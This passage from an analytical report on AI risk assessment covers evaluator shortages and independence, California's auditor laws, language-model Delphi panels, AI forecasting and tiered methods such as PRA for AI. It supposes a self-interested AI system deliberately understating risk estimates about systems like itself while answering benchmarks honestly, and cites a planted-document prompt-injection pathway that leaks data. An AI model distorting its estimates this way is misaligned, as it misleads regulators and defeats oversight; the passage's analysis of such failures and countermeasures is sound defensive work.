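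The number of evaluators is uncertain. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Assuming each has 10 to 50 specialists, the total would be between a few hundred and about 2,400. The organisations include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and consulting firms. They differ in size and funding. The UK institute is publicly funded, while METR takes no payment from AI companies but receives from them access to unreleased systems and computing power it does not fully pay for. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that philanthropy has filled part of the funding gap but is too small and unpredictable to support the field's growth.

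These people also get little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI systems' abilities in biology, five working days to examine the Astra model before its release, but gave it only four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. A human risk panel takes about 40. Even with twice the staff, SecureBio could not have run such a panel in four days, so any estimates would have to be made before evaluators receive the system.

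Embedded evaluators may ease this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of its own employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. Evaluators who follow a system through its development can start months before release. But evaluators embedded in one company cannot easily serve others, so this approach needs more of a small workforce for each developer.

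### California's verification and registry laws

California is trying to turn evaluation into a regulated profession. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell certain AI audits in the state without registering. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, in which the state recognises "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. Neither law requires developers to get an audit, though having one may reduce their legal liability.

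The registry will give a better count of auditors, but it will be a poor measure of how many people can estimate risk. The audits it covers examine the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Someone can be good at checking whether a company followed its own safety procedure without being able to estimate how likely a cyber attack is. Registration requires a list of qualifications and a description of the auditor's methods, but not scored forecasts.

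Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement them faster. The agencies must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom also convened four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that one of their questions was whether developers of frontier systems should have to host a verification organisation on site.

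The group's recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) carries the governor's announcement, which calls for mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set the baseline standards. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise. The legislature has yet to act on these proposals.

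If it does, California will have a duty closer to the one that made reactor owners pay for PRA. But this would create demand for testing and verification. It would produce more risk estimators only if the state's standards required estimates of harm, for instance by making licensed organisations predict trial results and publish their scores.

### Independence when developers pay

Rapid growth in the number of evaluators could make assessment worse. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can favour one that finds few problems, and a new firm that depends on two or three clients has good reason to please them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind California's registry, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in.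 A METR employee told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR takes no fees from those companies, so the pressure would remain even if developers stopped paying evaluators directly. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools.

In other industries, this has led to unreliable assessments. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions from consulting for it and ignored signs of fraud. Both cases involved large, established firms, so experience alone does not protect an assessor's judgement.

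Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors, rotate them between companies and set minimum qualifications. In 2025, a contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million is five times the $2 million for 27 part-time panellists. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled money. California's expert group suggests considering a more direct solution, in which state officials would assign evaluators to developers.

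Either scheme would stop a developer from choosing a favourable assessor, but personal ties would remain. METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work for them. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Banning everyone with such ties would shrink the pool that the state is trying to enlarge. California's registry law has a narrower rule, which bars an auditor from checking its own earlier work or assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months. A former OpenAI engineer could still audit Anthropic, so the rule excludes few people.

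One drawback of legal duties, according to Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. One possible remedy is for evaluators to publish their work so that others can judge its quality. Publication would help more with risk estimates than with a verdict of "compliant", because readers could challenge each number and later compare it with events.

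In the nuclear industry, plant owners paid for their own assessments and public officials reviewed them. A review cost a fraction of the original study, so a few independent experts could check the work of many more company analysts. The same arrangement would let an AI regulator use developers' specialists, who are among the few people who know frontier systems well, without having to trust their conclusions. But reviewers need nearly the same skills as the people they check, and the NRC's reviews took at least nine months. An AI regulator would have to finish in weeks, which is realistic only if the scenarios, baselines and most of the estimates have passed review before a new system appears.

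## Using language models in place of some experts

Language models might remove much of the need to train experts or hire them for more hours. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reran SaferAI's ransomware study with language models as the panellists. The run with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cost $11 and took 11 minutes, while the human panel cost about $10,000 and took about eight weeks. At $11 a panel, updating all 27 risk models twice a year would cost about $600, and the 216 panels a year that loss-of-control risks might require would cost about $2,400. If the language models' estimates were as good as a human panel's, the fourth premise would be false.

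### How Scalable Delphi works

The procedure copies the Delphi method, with language models as both panellists and facilitator.

1. An analyst writes an evidence package, which defines the quantity, states the assumptions and gives the relevant data. For ransomware, it contains the baseline values and the hardest task that the AI system can solve.
2. Software sends the package to a language model five times, each time with a different persona. The cyber personas are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
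3. Each persona produces an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons, without access to the others' answers.
4. A language model acting as mediator summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. It does not attribute views or recommend a number.
5. Each persona receives the summary and confirms or revises its estimate.
6. Software combines the final estimates, using the mean for most quantities and the median for skewed ones.

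People only have to specify the problem. Because every input is written down, an analyst can also remove a piece of evidence, reword the question or switch models, then rerun the panel and see what changes.

### Testing estimates that nobody can check

Language models already have a record of forecasting events that anyone can later check, such as whether ransomware will shut down a hospital in Ohio before July. But a risk model needs rates under stated assumptions, such as the share of a criminal group's attacks on small companies that would succeed if the group had a given AI system. Those estimates are harder to check, because a single successful attack is compatible with a rate of 5% or 50%, and the assumptions may never hold exactly.

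Lorenz and Fritz therefore look for ways the estimates could fail. A reliable estimator should be accurate on similar quantities that somebody has measured, and become more accurate as it receives more relevant evidence. Failing either test would disqualify an estimator, although its estimates of harm could still be wrong if it passed both.

The measured quantities were AI systems' scores on three hacking benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. The panel predicted each score in turn, seeing only the others. For the two frontier models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

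Some of this success was easy to achieve. BountyBench has three kinds of task, and AI systems repair flaws far more often than they detect them. Predicting the average for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79 without any knowledge of the individual systems. When Lorenz and Fritz measured the panel's correlation on BountyBench within each kind of task, it was only 0.71.

They then replaced the names of the AI systems and benchmarks with neutral labels. The correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. A panellist who guesses near the average of the visible scores would produce negative correlations, because hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low one raises it. Restoring the systems' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark without naming the systems hardly helped.

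The panel's estimates therefore depended on knowledge of particular AI products, though not simply on memorised scores. Errors were about three to four times larger when Lorenz and Fritz prompted the models to recall Cybench scores without any context.

### From benchmark scores to harm

Predicting a benchmark score requires turning a rough impression of an AI system into a number, which is one of the abilities a risk panel needs. But the task involves no criminals, victims or defenders, and panellists have unusually helpful evidence for it. When they predict a hidden Cybench score, they have the scores of 19 other AI systems on the same scale. Nobody has a comparable list of ransomware groups' success rates with different AI systems.

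The panel's largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden system had outperformed every system shown to the panel. Risk assessors are usually most interested in systems like this.

A convincing explanation doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. In one example, a panellist estimated OpenAI's GPT-4o's score on Cybench at around 30% because the model seemed weaker than two Claude models and stronger than o3-mini. Murray and colleagues give its actual score as 12.5%.

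The stated ranges were less reliable than the estimates. The true score fell inside a panellist's plausible range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

### Agreement with three human studies

Comparisons with human experts are weaker evidence because experts can be wrong, but these comparisons do cover questions about harm. In the malware workshop run by Murray and colleagues, the two expert groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. But a panel that closely matches Group A must be far from Group B, which may have been right.

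In the ransomware study, both language-model panels stayed close to the human medians for probabilities. They diverged on the numbers of criminal groups and attempts, and on one question about ransoms they started far too low.

The question about ransoms was ambiguous. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was then what the average ransom is across all successful attacks. The human panellists gave the average among victims who pay, as the organisers had intended. Four of the five personas on each language model instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The risk model applies the 30% separately, so using their answers would have counted the refusals twice.

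Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. Every persona's initial estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. A human panel would have had to reconvene to make this correction.

But the human panel's answers had revealed the gap. Claude Opus 4.1's written reasons did not mention the multiplication, which appeared only in its longer reasoning traces. The Delphi process also made the error worse. One Claude persona had read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary showed that this was an outlier, the persona lowered its estimate to $275,000.

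The third comparison was with a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the human median was 120 mm and both language models' medians were about 65 mm. For 2300, the two language models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The study was published before the models' training ended, so its results may have been in their training data, but the models evidently did not just repeat them.

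Lorenz and Fritz also gave GPT-5.1 newer observations of the ice sheets, and its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. For 2300 under high warming, the median dropped from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The observations covered only a few years and departed from the earlier trend by 0.1 or 0.2 mm per ice sheet, which is less than their margins of error. A lack of acceleration might justify some reduction, but Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that this one was the right size. Their experiment shows only that new evidence changes the estimates.

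### What SaferAI found with its own estimator

SaferAI built its estimator separately, but the two projects are not fully independent because Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report. SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert personas and instructed it to break each benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate and check what its range implied before answering. SaferAI used only one round of estimates because a second had not noticeably improved them in early trials. A cybersecurity expert then looked through all the values for implausible ones.

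For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI could compare the language model's estimates with those of its human panel. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were often lower than the panel's, by up to 70%.

Comparing probabilities overstates how closely the panels agreed, because both started from the same baseline and neither could exceed 100%. For example, if the baseline is 60%, the human panel's estimate is 75%, and the language model's estimate is 70.5%, the model's estimate is only 6% lower than the humans'. But the uplift it implies is 30% lower (10.5 percentage points instead of 15).

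The ransom ambiguity may explain some of the gap on quantities. A panellist who starts from $165,000 instead of $550,000 is exactly 70% too low. This error would reduce expected damage by only about 14%, though, because most of the damage per attack is the $650,000 recovery cost.

Some of the language model's estimates were also inconsistent. For some factors, the estimated risk fell as the tasks got harder, which should never happen because each capability level includes all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how closely each task resembled the attack step. They also allow that its estimates may have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking did.

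In two other scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware against a large company, the estimator's figures implied that the best AI systems of late 2025 reduced the total risk. The rationales in its output included that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Narrower ranges also contributed to the reduction. In the earlier example, the most likely value was 200 attempts, the range was 100 to 900, and the mean was 300. If the estimator raises the most likely value by 5%, to 210, but narrows the range to between 150 and 270, the mean falls by 30%, to 210.

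### How a low count carries into the total

Errors in counts matter so much because nothing limits them and the risk model multiplies them together. If all five of the attack steps that the human panel estimated were 6% too low, the chance of a successful attack would be 27% too low. If the number of groups and the number of attempts were each 70% too low, the total would be

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

or about a eleventh of what it should be. SaferAI did find differences of more than a factor of ten between the total increases in risk implied by its human and language-model panels.

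Scaling up the language model's counts to correct for this would be unsafe, and the results from Lorenz and Fritz show why. The table gives the final median counts for the most capable AI system in the ransomware study. The last row is an illustration that keeps the baseline's 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per success.

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
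| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |
| Expected damage per year | $102 million | $614 million | $429 million | $8.1 billion |

GPT-5.1's counts give a total 30% below the human panel's, while Claude Opus 4.1's give a total 13 times higher than the panel's. SaferAI's estimator, which ran on a different Claude model, erred on the low side, so no single correction factor would fix all three.

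Readers can't tell from the written reasons which estimate to believe. Both language models' reasons included the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but in the first round GPT-5.1's estimate multiplied the number of groups by about 2.7 and Claude Opus 4.1's by about 18. Lorenz and Fritz classified 1,862 written reasons by the kinds of argument they contained. The kinds of argument explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained.

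### How AI forecasters compare with superforecasters

AI systems have caught up with very good human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. The main comparisons are the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several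 systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, disputes the comparison. It points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and so without much of their usual advantage. The institute adjusts statistically for the two-year gap and accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

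Metaculus avoids this problem by recruiting new professional forecasters each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, gives the newest results, in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap could easily be due to chance, but this does not prove that the two teams are equally good. The four best individual forecasters were all human. In September, an AI system won a separate competition, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times.

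These questions resolve within months and often have plenty of public evidence, sometimes including a market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it received. Copying a good market price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but there is no market price for the chance that a criminal group gains administrator rights using a particular AI system.

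Risk panels also ask the kinds of questions on which AI forecasters have the weakest record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies conditional, causal and long-term questions, and questions about AI progress, as the main unknowns. For example, "How many more attacks would succeed if criminals had this system?" is conditional and causal, and it concerns AI. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on such questions.

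### Five personas on one model

Unlike five human experts, the five personas on a panel all share the same training. In the ransomware study, first-round estimates from two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4.

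Adding personas does little to reduce errors that a model makes in every role. In the malware study, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas, and the panel's estimates moved by only two or three points. Using models from several developers should help more, though these models learn from much of the same text. The quality of the models also matters. On Metaculus, the team of the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points.

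Close agreement also makes the uncertainty look too small. SaferAI's human panellists gave wider ranges for more capable AI systems, with a growing chance of very large losses. The language model's ranges showed no such pattern. A regulator relying on the model's ranges would therefore underestimate the chance of damage above $1 billion, even if the central estimate was right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread, rather than the final spread, and the disagreement between different models as signs of uncertainty.

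### Systems that judge their own kind

A more fundamental objection is that the method is circular, because a language model that estimates how much AI helps criminals is assessing systems much like itself. If it overestimates how useful such systems are, or misses an ability that nobody has discovered yet, its risk estimate will contain the same mistake.

The problem grows when language models also rank the benchmark tasks, as they did for SaferAI. If language models wrongly rate a certain kind of task as easy, the ranking places an AI system that solves it at too low a capability level. The same error leads the estimator to assign too little uplift to that level, so the two results agree.

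Human experts are also subject to this circularity, since much of what they know about AI comes from using it. An assessor can avoid having a system judge itself by using a different model. Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, predicted benchmark scores about as well as the frontier models did, so a regulator would not have to depend on the developer it is assessing. But a different model may have the same blind spot, and only outside evidence, such as a trial on a practice network, can correct for that. Because such trials can test technical attack steps, circularity is less serious for those steps than for estimates of the number of future criminals or the risk of losing control of an AI system.

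When the risk being assessed is loss of control, a language model's estimates might also be deliberately distorted. A system with goals of its own might understate the danger from systems like itself to avoid restrictions, or a developer might train a model to give reassuring estimates. If the estimates for the number of groups, the number of attempts and each of the five attack steps were all 5% too low, the estimate of expected damage would be 30% too low, even though each error would be smaller than the normal gap between human and language-model estimates. Good benchmark scores could not rule out such distortion, because a system might answer benchmark questions honestly and distort only the answers that affect a release.

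Assessors can make such distortion harder by using models from rival developers and by comparing answers to differently worded versions of the same question. They can also conceal which AI system they are assessing. Hiding systems' names ruined the predictions of benchmark scores, but it would do little harm in SaferAI's method, where the question describes the hardest task a system can solve without needing to name it. None of these precautions would reliably expose models that all distort their answers in the same direction.

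### Whether policymakers would accept the numbers

Regulators can make little use of an estimate they cannot defend, even if it is a good one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that people will accept a figure such as 11% more readily from a machine than from an unknown human forecaster. But the article also shows that people can quickly lose this trust. When two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development at 1% and 2.2%, the author, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside the range in which they are reliable.

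He may well be right, but an AI company could say the same about an estimate that its product is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification that a reasonable sceptic would accept applies here too. A language model's record of forecasting elections and share prices does not show that it can estimate criminals' success rates.

A company that disputes a language-model panel's result can rerun the panel for a few dollars and show which assumption matters. Defenders can argue that this makes the process unusually open to inspection, but it also makes it easy to try different setups until one gives a convenient answer. In the ransomware illustration, switching from GPT-5.1 to Claude Opus 4.1 multiplied the expected damage by 19. A regulator would need to fix the models, the wording and the method of combining answers before an assessment begins, and publish them afterwards. Someone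 would also have to be accountable for these choices. Jackson and colleagues argue that who builds and validates a risk model cannot be separated from its technical design.

### What to delegate now

The evidence supports using language models for the parts of an assessment where errors are small or easy to find, and people for the rest.

| Task | Who should do it now | Main check |
|---|---|---|
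| Trying out questions before a panel meets | Language models | Organisers look for unintended readings |
| Rerunning a risk model with changed assumptions | Language models | Modeller checks whether the changes make sense |
| Probabilities at low and middle capability levels | Language models from several developers | Specialists review them and re-estimate a sample |
| Probabilities at the highest capability level | Human panel | Trials, where possible |
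| Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | Human panel | Crime and insurance records |
| Choice of scenarios and decisions based on the result | People | Independent review |

Language models are safest to use for testing questions before experts answer them, because a model's misreading does almost no harm at that stage. If SaferAI had tested its questions this way, it would probably have noticed that the ransom question was ambiguous before nine specialists answered it.

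This division would nearly halve the number of estimates each panellist makes in the ransomware scenario, from 50 per round to 26. The human panel would still estimate four quantities at all five capability levels, but it would estimate the six probabilities only at the highest level. If other scenarios have a similar mix of quantities and probabilities, and the work shrinks in proportion to the number of estimates, the number of specialists needed to update 27 risk models twice a year would fall from 122 to about 63.

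The reviews would reduce this saving. SaferAI relied on one expert to review all its language model's values, and someone checking thousands of plausible numbers may approve too many of them. It would be better for specialists to estimate a random sample of the values without seeing the language model's answers, then compare the two sets. If the estimates for a scenario differ widely, the organisers would have to convene a full panel for it.

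## Matching the depth of an assessment to the danger

Language models can reduce the expert hours each assessment takes, while tiered assessment saves hours by giving most systems a lighter assessment. In the earlier estimates, loss of control created most of the demand for panels, because each of 20 new systems a year needed nine panels of its own. If only four of the 20 needed them, the yearly total would fall from 216 panels to 72, and the number of specialists from 486 to 162. The other 16 systems would still get a lighter assessment, and the savings are worthwhile only if that assessment is good enough.

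### Tiers, ratings and thresholds

In a tiered assessment, a rule fixed in advance assigns each system or scenario to a level of work. The rule uses evidence that is easy to gather, such as a screening test or a description of how people will use the system. The level determines how many hazards assessors look for, whether they estimate probabilities, and who makes and checks the estimates.

In AI policy, "tier" can also mean a category of expected harm with its own safeguards, as in *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. Somebody must estimate a system's risk before assigning it to one of these tiers, so the tiers are ratings of risk.

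| Term | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment tier | How much work assessors do | A system that can run code gets a human panel on cyber attack |
| Risk rating | How dangerous the system appears once they have done it | The risk of cyber attack is "high" |
| Capability threshold | Which ability triggers a further duty | A system that can break into a small company's network needs stronger safeguards |

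A system can receive the deepest assessment and still get the lowest risk rating. A low rating from a light assessment may mean that the system is safe or that the assessors did too little to find the danger. Assessors can also use a rating to choose the next tier of assessment, for instance by convening a panel to study a serious attack path found in a quick review.

### Chemical plants and aircraft

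Chemical engineers decide how deeply to analyze each accident scenario in a plant. They usually begin with a hazard review. People who know the plant go through it section by section and ask what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a temperature rose. They list the safeguards but calculate little or nothing. If a scenario could have serious consequences, or the team can't judge whether the safeguards are enough, it gets a layer-of-protection analysis, a simplified calculation that typically uses values rounded to powers of ten. The few scenarios that are too complex for this method, or too important to settle with rough figures, get a full quantitative analysis, with detailed failure models and simulations of how a fire or gas cloud would spread.

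Suppose a vessel will burst if its cooling fails and nothing else intervenes (the values are illustrative). The cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The vessel would burst about once in 10,000 years. If the company's limit is once in 100,000 years, the plant needs another safeguard that works at least nine times in ten. The calculation takes minutes once the engineers have the values, but it assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the alarm uses the same sensor as the cooling controls, one broken sensor could stop the cooling and silence the alarm. Engineers then leave the alarm out of the calculation, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years. Safeguards around an AI system can share a weakness too, for example if one trick gets a request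 past both the prompt filter and the answer filter.

Aircraft engineers list what each part of the aircraft does, ask what would happen if it failed, and classify the failure by severity on a scale that runs up to "catastrophic". For a minor failure, a design review is usually enough. For a more serious one, they may be able to point to a similar part with a good service record. For the worst failures, regulators normally expect numerical analysis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American limit, under which a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

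On an aircraft, a passenger's reading light needs less analysis than the controls that raise and lower the nose. Engineers check that the light can't start a fire or disturb other equipment, but they don't need to know how often the light itself fails. For the controls, they do need a failure rate. If there are two independent channels and each fails once in 10,000 flight-hours, both will fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the acceptable rate. A third independent channel reduces this to once in a trillion hours. But if one in 10,000 channel failures has a cause that disables all three, such as a shared power supply, the controls will again fail completely once in 100 million hours. The people who do this analysis therefore need to be able to find shared causes as well as calculate failure rates.

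Software doesn't fit this calculation, because it doesn't wear out and nobody can give a reliable rate for undiscovered errors. The aviation industry instead uses design assurance levels, which Wisakanto and colleagues cite as an example of turning probabilistic analysis into concrete requirements. The worse the consequences of a software error, the more rigorously developers must specify, review and test the code. Under the DO-178C standard, the top level has 71 objectives, the second lowest 26 and the lowest none. An AI regulator could likewise require more evidence about more dangerous systems without requiring a probability. Sorting AI systems into levels would be harder, because a general-purpose system doesn't have a known function as an aircraft part does.

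### How PRA for AI works

PRA for AI, the framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, has eleven levels of depth. The first step of an assessment is to choose one, according to PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*.

The assessors then work through a list of about 60 aspects of the system, organized into four categories and ten groups. The categories are capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as biology; affordances, meaning the access and resources that let the system act; and impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems that the system could harm. Starting from aspects is meant to stop assessors from examining only the dangers that are already widely discussed.

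For each aspect, assessors ask what harm would become possible if that aspect were as strong as it plausibly could be while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from both competence and incompetence, since a system might plan an effective cyber attack or give bad advice to the operators of a power station.

Next, assessors trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm. In one example from the paper, an attacker plants a document among the files an AI system consults. The system later reads the document, follows its hidden instructions and sends private data to a stranger. Assessors can find this pathway by working forward from the system's ability to take in documents or backward from the leak.

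Finally, they place the pathway in a likelihood band and a severity band. Suppose they estimate a 50% chance that someone attempts a certain attack during the period. In a test, 30% of attempts got past the safety filter, so they use 30% for that step, and they put the chance of mass casualties after that at 2%. Multiplying the three gives 0.3%, which falls in the band from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the attack would kill 2,000 people, it falls in the third severity band (700 to 40,000 deaths). A table converts the two bands into a risk level between 0 and 9.

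### The eleven levels

In the code for every level except the shallowest, the first digit shows how finely assessors divide the system, the second is 2 if they examine interactions between aspects, and the third is 1 if they examine how harm spreads through society.

| Level | Where assessors look for risks | Interactions | Spread through society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 008 | Aspect groups, within a focused range | No | No |
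| 010 | Aspect groups | No | No |
| 020 | Aspect groups | Yes | No |
| 110 | Aspect groups, considering individual aspects | No | No |
| 111 | Aspect groups, considering individual aspects | No | Yes |
| 120 | Aspect groups, considering individual aspects | Yes | No |
| 121 | Aspect groups, considering individual aspects | Yes | Yes |
| 210 | Individual aspects | No | No |
| 211 | Individual aspects | No | Yes |
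| 220 | Individual aspects | Yes | No |
| 221 | Individual aspects | Yes | Yes |

Levels 008 to 020 omit the individual aspects within each group. For example, high-risk knowledge is one group covering software, critical infrastructure, physical science, life science and social science, so an assessor who thinks mainly of hacking may overlook biology. At levels 110 to 121, assessors consider all five fields but still assess the group as a whole. From level 210, they assess each field separately.

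Assessment levels that leave out interactions between aspects of a system can miss dangers that no single aspect creates. A system that reasons well, knows a lot about cybersecurity and has privileged access to a network could plan an attack that would be impossible if any one of the three were missing. Levels that leave out how harm spreads through society can miss harms that grow after release. In the paper's example, biased medical diagnoses become a public health problem when many hospitals use similar systems and adapt their practices to them. At the levels that include this spread, assessors check 26 mechanisms by which it can happen.

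PRA for AI recommends level 120 for a standard assessment. The levels differ in scope, and how many hours a lighter one saves depends on the system. As a rough example, if assessors write three scenarios for each group or aspect and spend two hours on each, ten groups take 60 hours and 60 aspects take 360. Sixty aspects also form almost 1,800 pairs. Ten minutes on each pair would add another 300 hours, so the deeper assessment would take about eleven times as long as the lighter one. These working times are invented, but they show why few organisations would choose the deepest level for every release.

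Even a level 221 assessment may not be intensive in the sense used here. A single assessor may carry it out, although Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend a team, and it does not by itself include a panel of outside experts or an independent review. The extra work at this level goes mostly into covering more hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less depth in exchange because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI made the opposite choice when it studied nine cyber scenarios in detail. A good tiered scheme would need to search broadly for hazards first, then use a panel to assess the few scenarios that look most dangerous.

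Ratings from assessments of different depths are also hard to compare. The report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios for each aspect group, so adding scenarios can raise the rating but never lower it. Suppose a light assessment considers 10 scenarios, the worst of which is at risk level 4. A deeper one considers the same 10 and 40 more, the worst of which is at risk level 7. The rating rises from 4 to 7 although the system is the same. A developer could therefore make a system look safer by choosing a shallow assessment. Each report has a code that shows the assessment level, such as AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T for a team assessment at level 120, but a reader who sees only the rating won't know how deep the assessment was.

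The tool is an early version, labeled "alpha" in the code, and the project page lists a detailed case study among its planned additions. Until several teams assess the same systems at different levels, nobody can say how often the lighter levels miss a serious risk.

### Hazard analysis without probabilities

Lower tiers can also use qualitative methods. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation, rail and other high-hazard industries. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which may involve people and organisations as well as technology. Analysts carry out four steps:

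1. They list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands pass between them and what feedback comes back.
3. They ask how each command could become unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command.

Suppose staff at an AI company can suspend an account that someone is using for cyber attacks. They might fail to suspend it, suspend the wrong one, act after the attack is over, or restore the account too soon. An analyst who asks why they might act too late could discover that alerts go to an inbox nobody reads at weekends. The company can fix this without knowing the probability of an attack.

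The method requires people who know how the company operates, but they don't need to be calibrated forecasters. In a pilot at Google, two engineers used it part-time for five months to study the reliability of an online service. According to Google's account, which Mylius cites, they found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If the engineers spent half their time on the analysis, it took about 800 hours, more than three times the higher estimate for one SaferAI panel. The comparison is rough because the panel's hours exclude building the risk model, but it suggests that qualitative work can be time-consuming too. Mylius thinks language models could do more of the analysis because the steps are systematic.

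A list of unsafe commands is not enough for a regulator to determine whether the expected damage exceeds a limit, or for a company to decide which of 50 weaknesses to fix first. Such a list would work best as the equivalent of the chemical engineers' hazard review, with a calculation for the few scenarios where the answer depends on a number.

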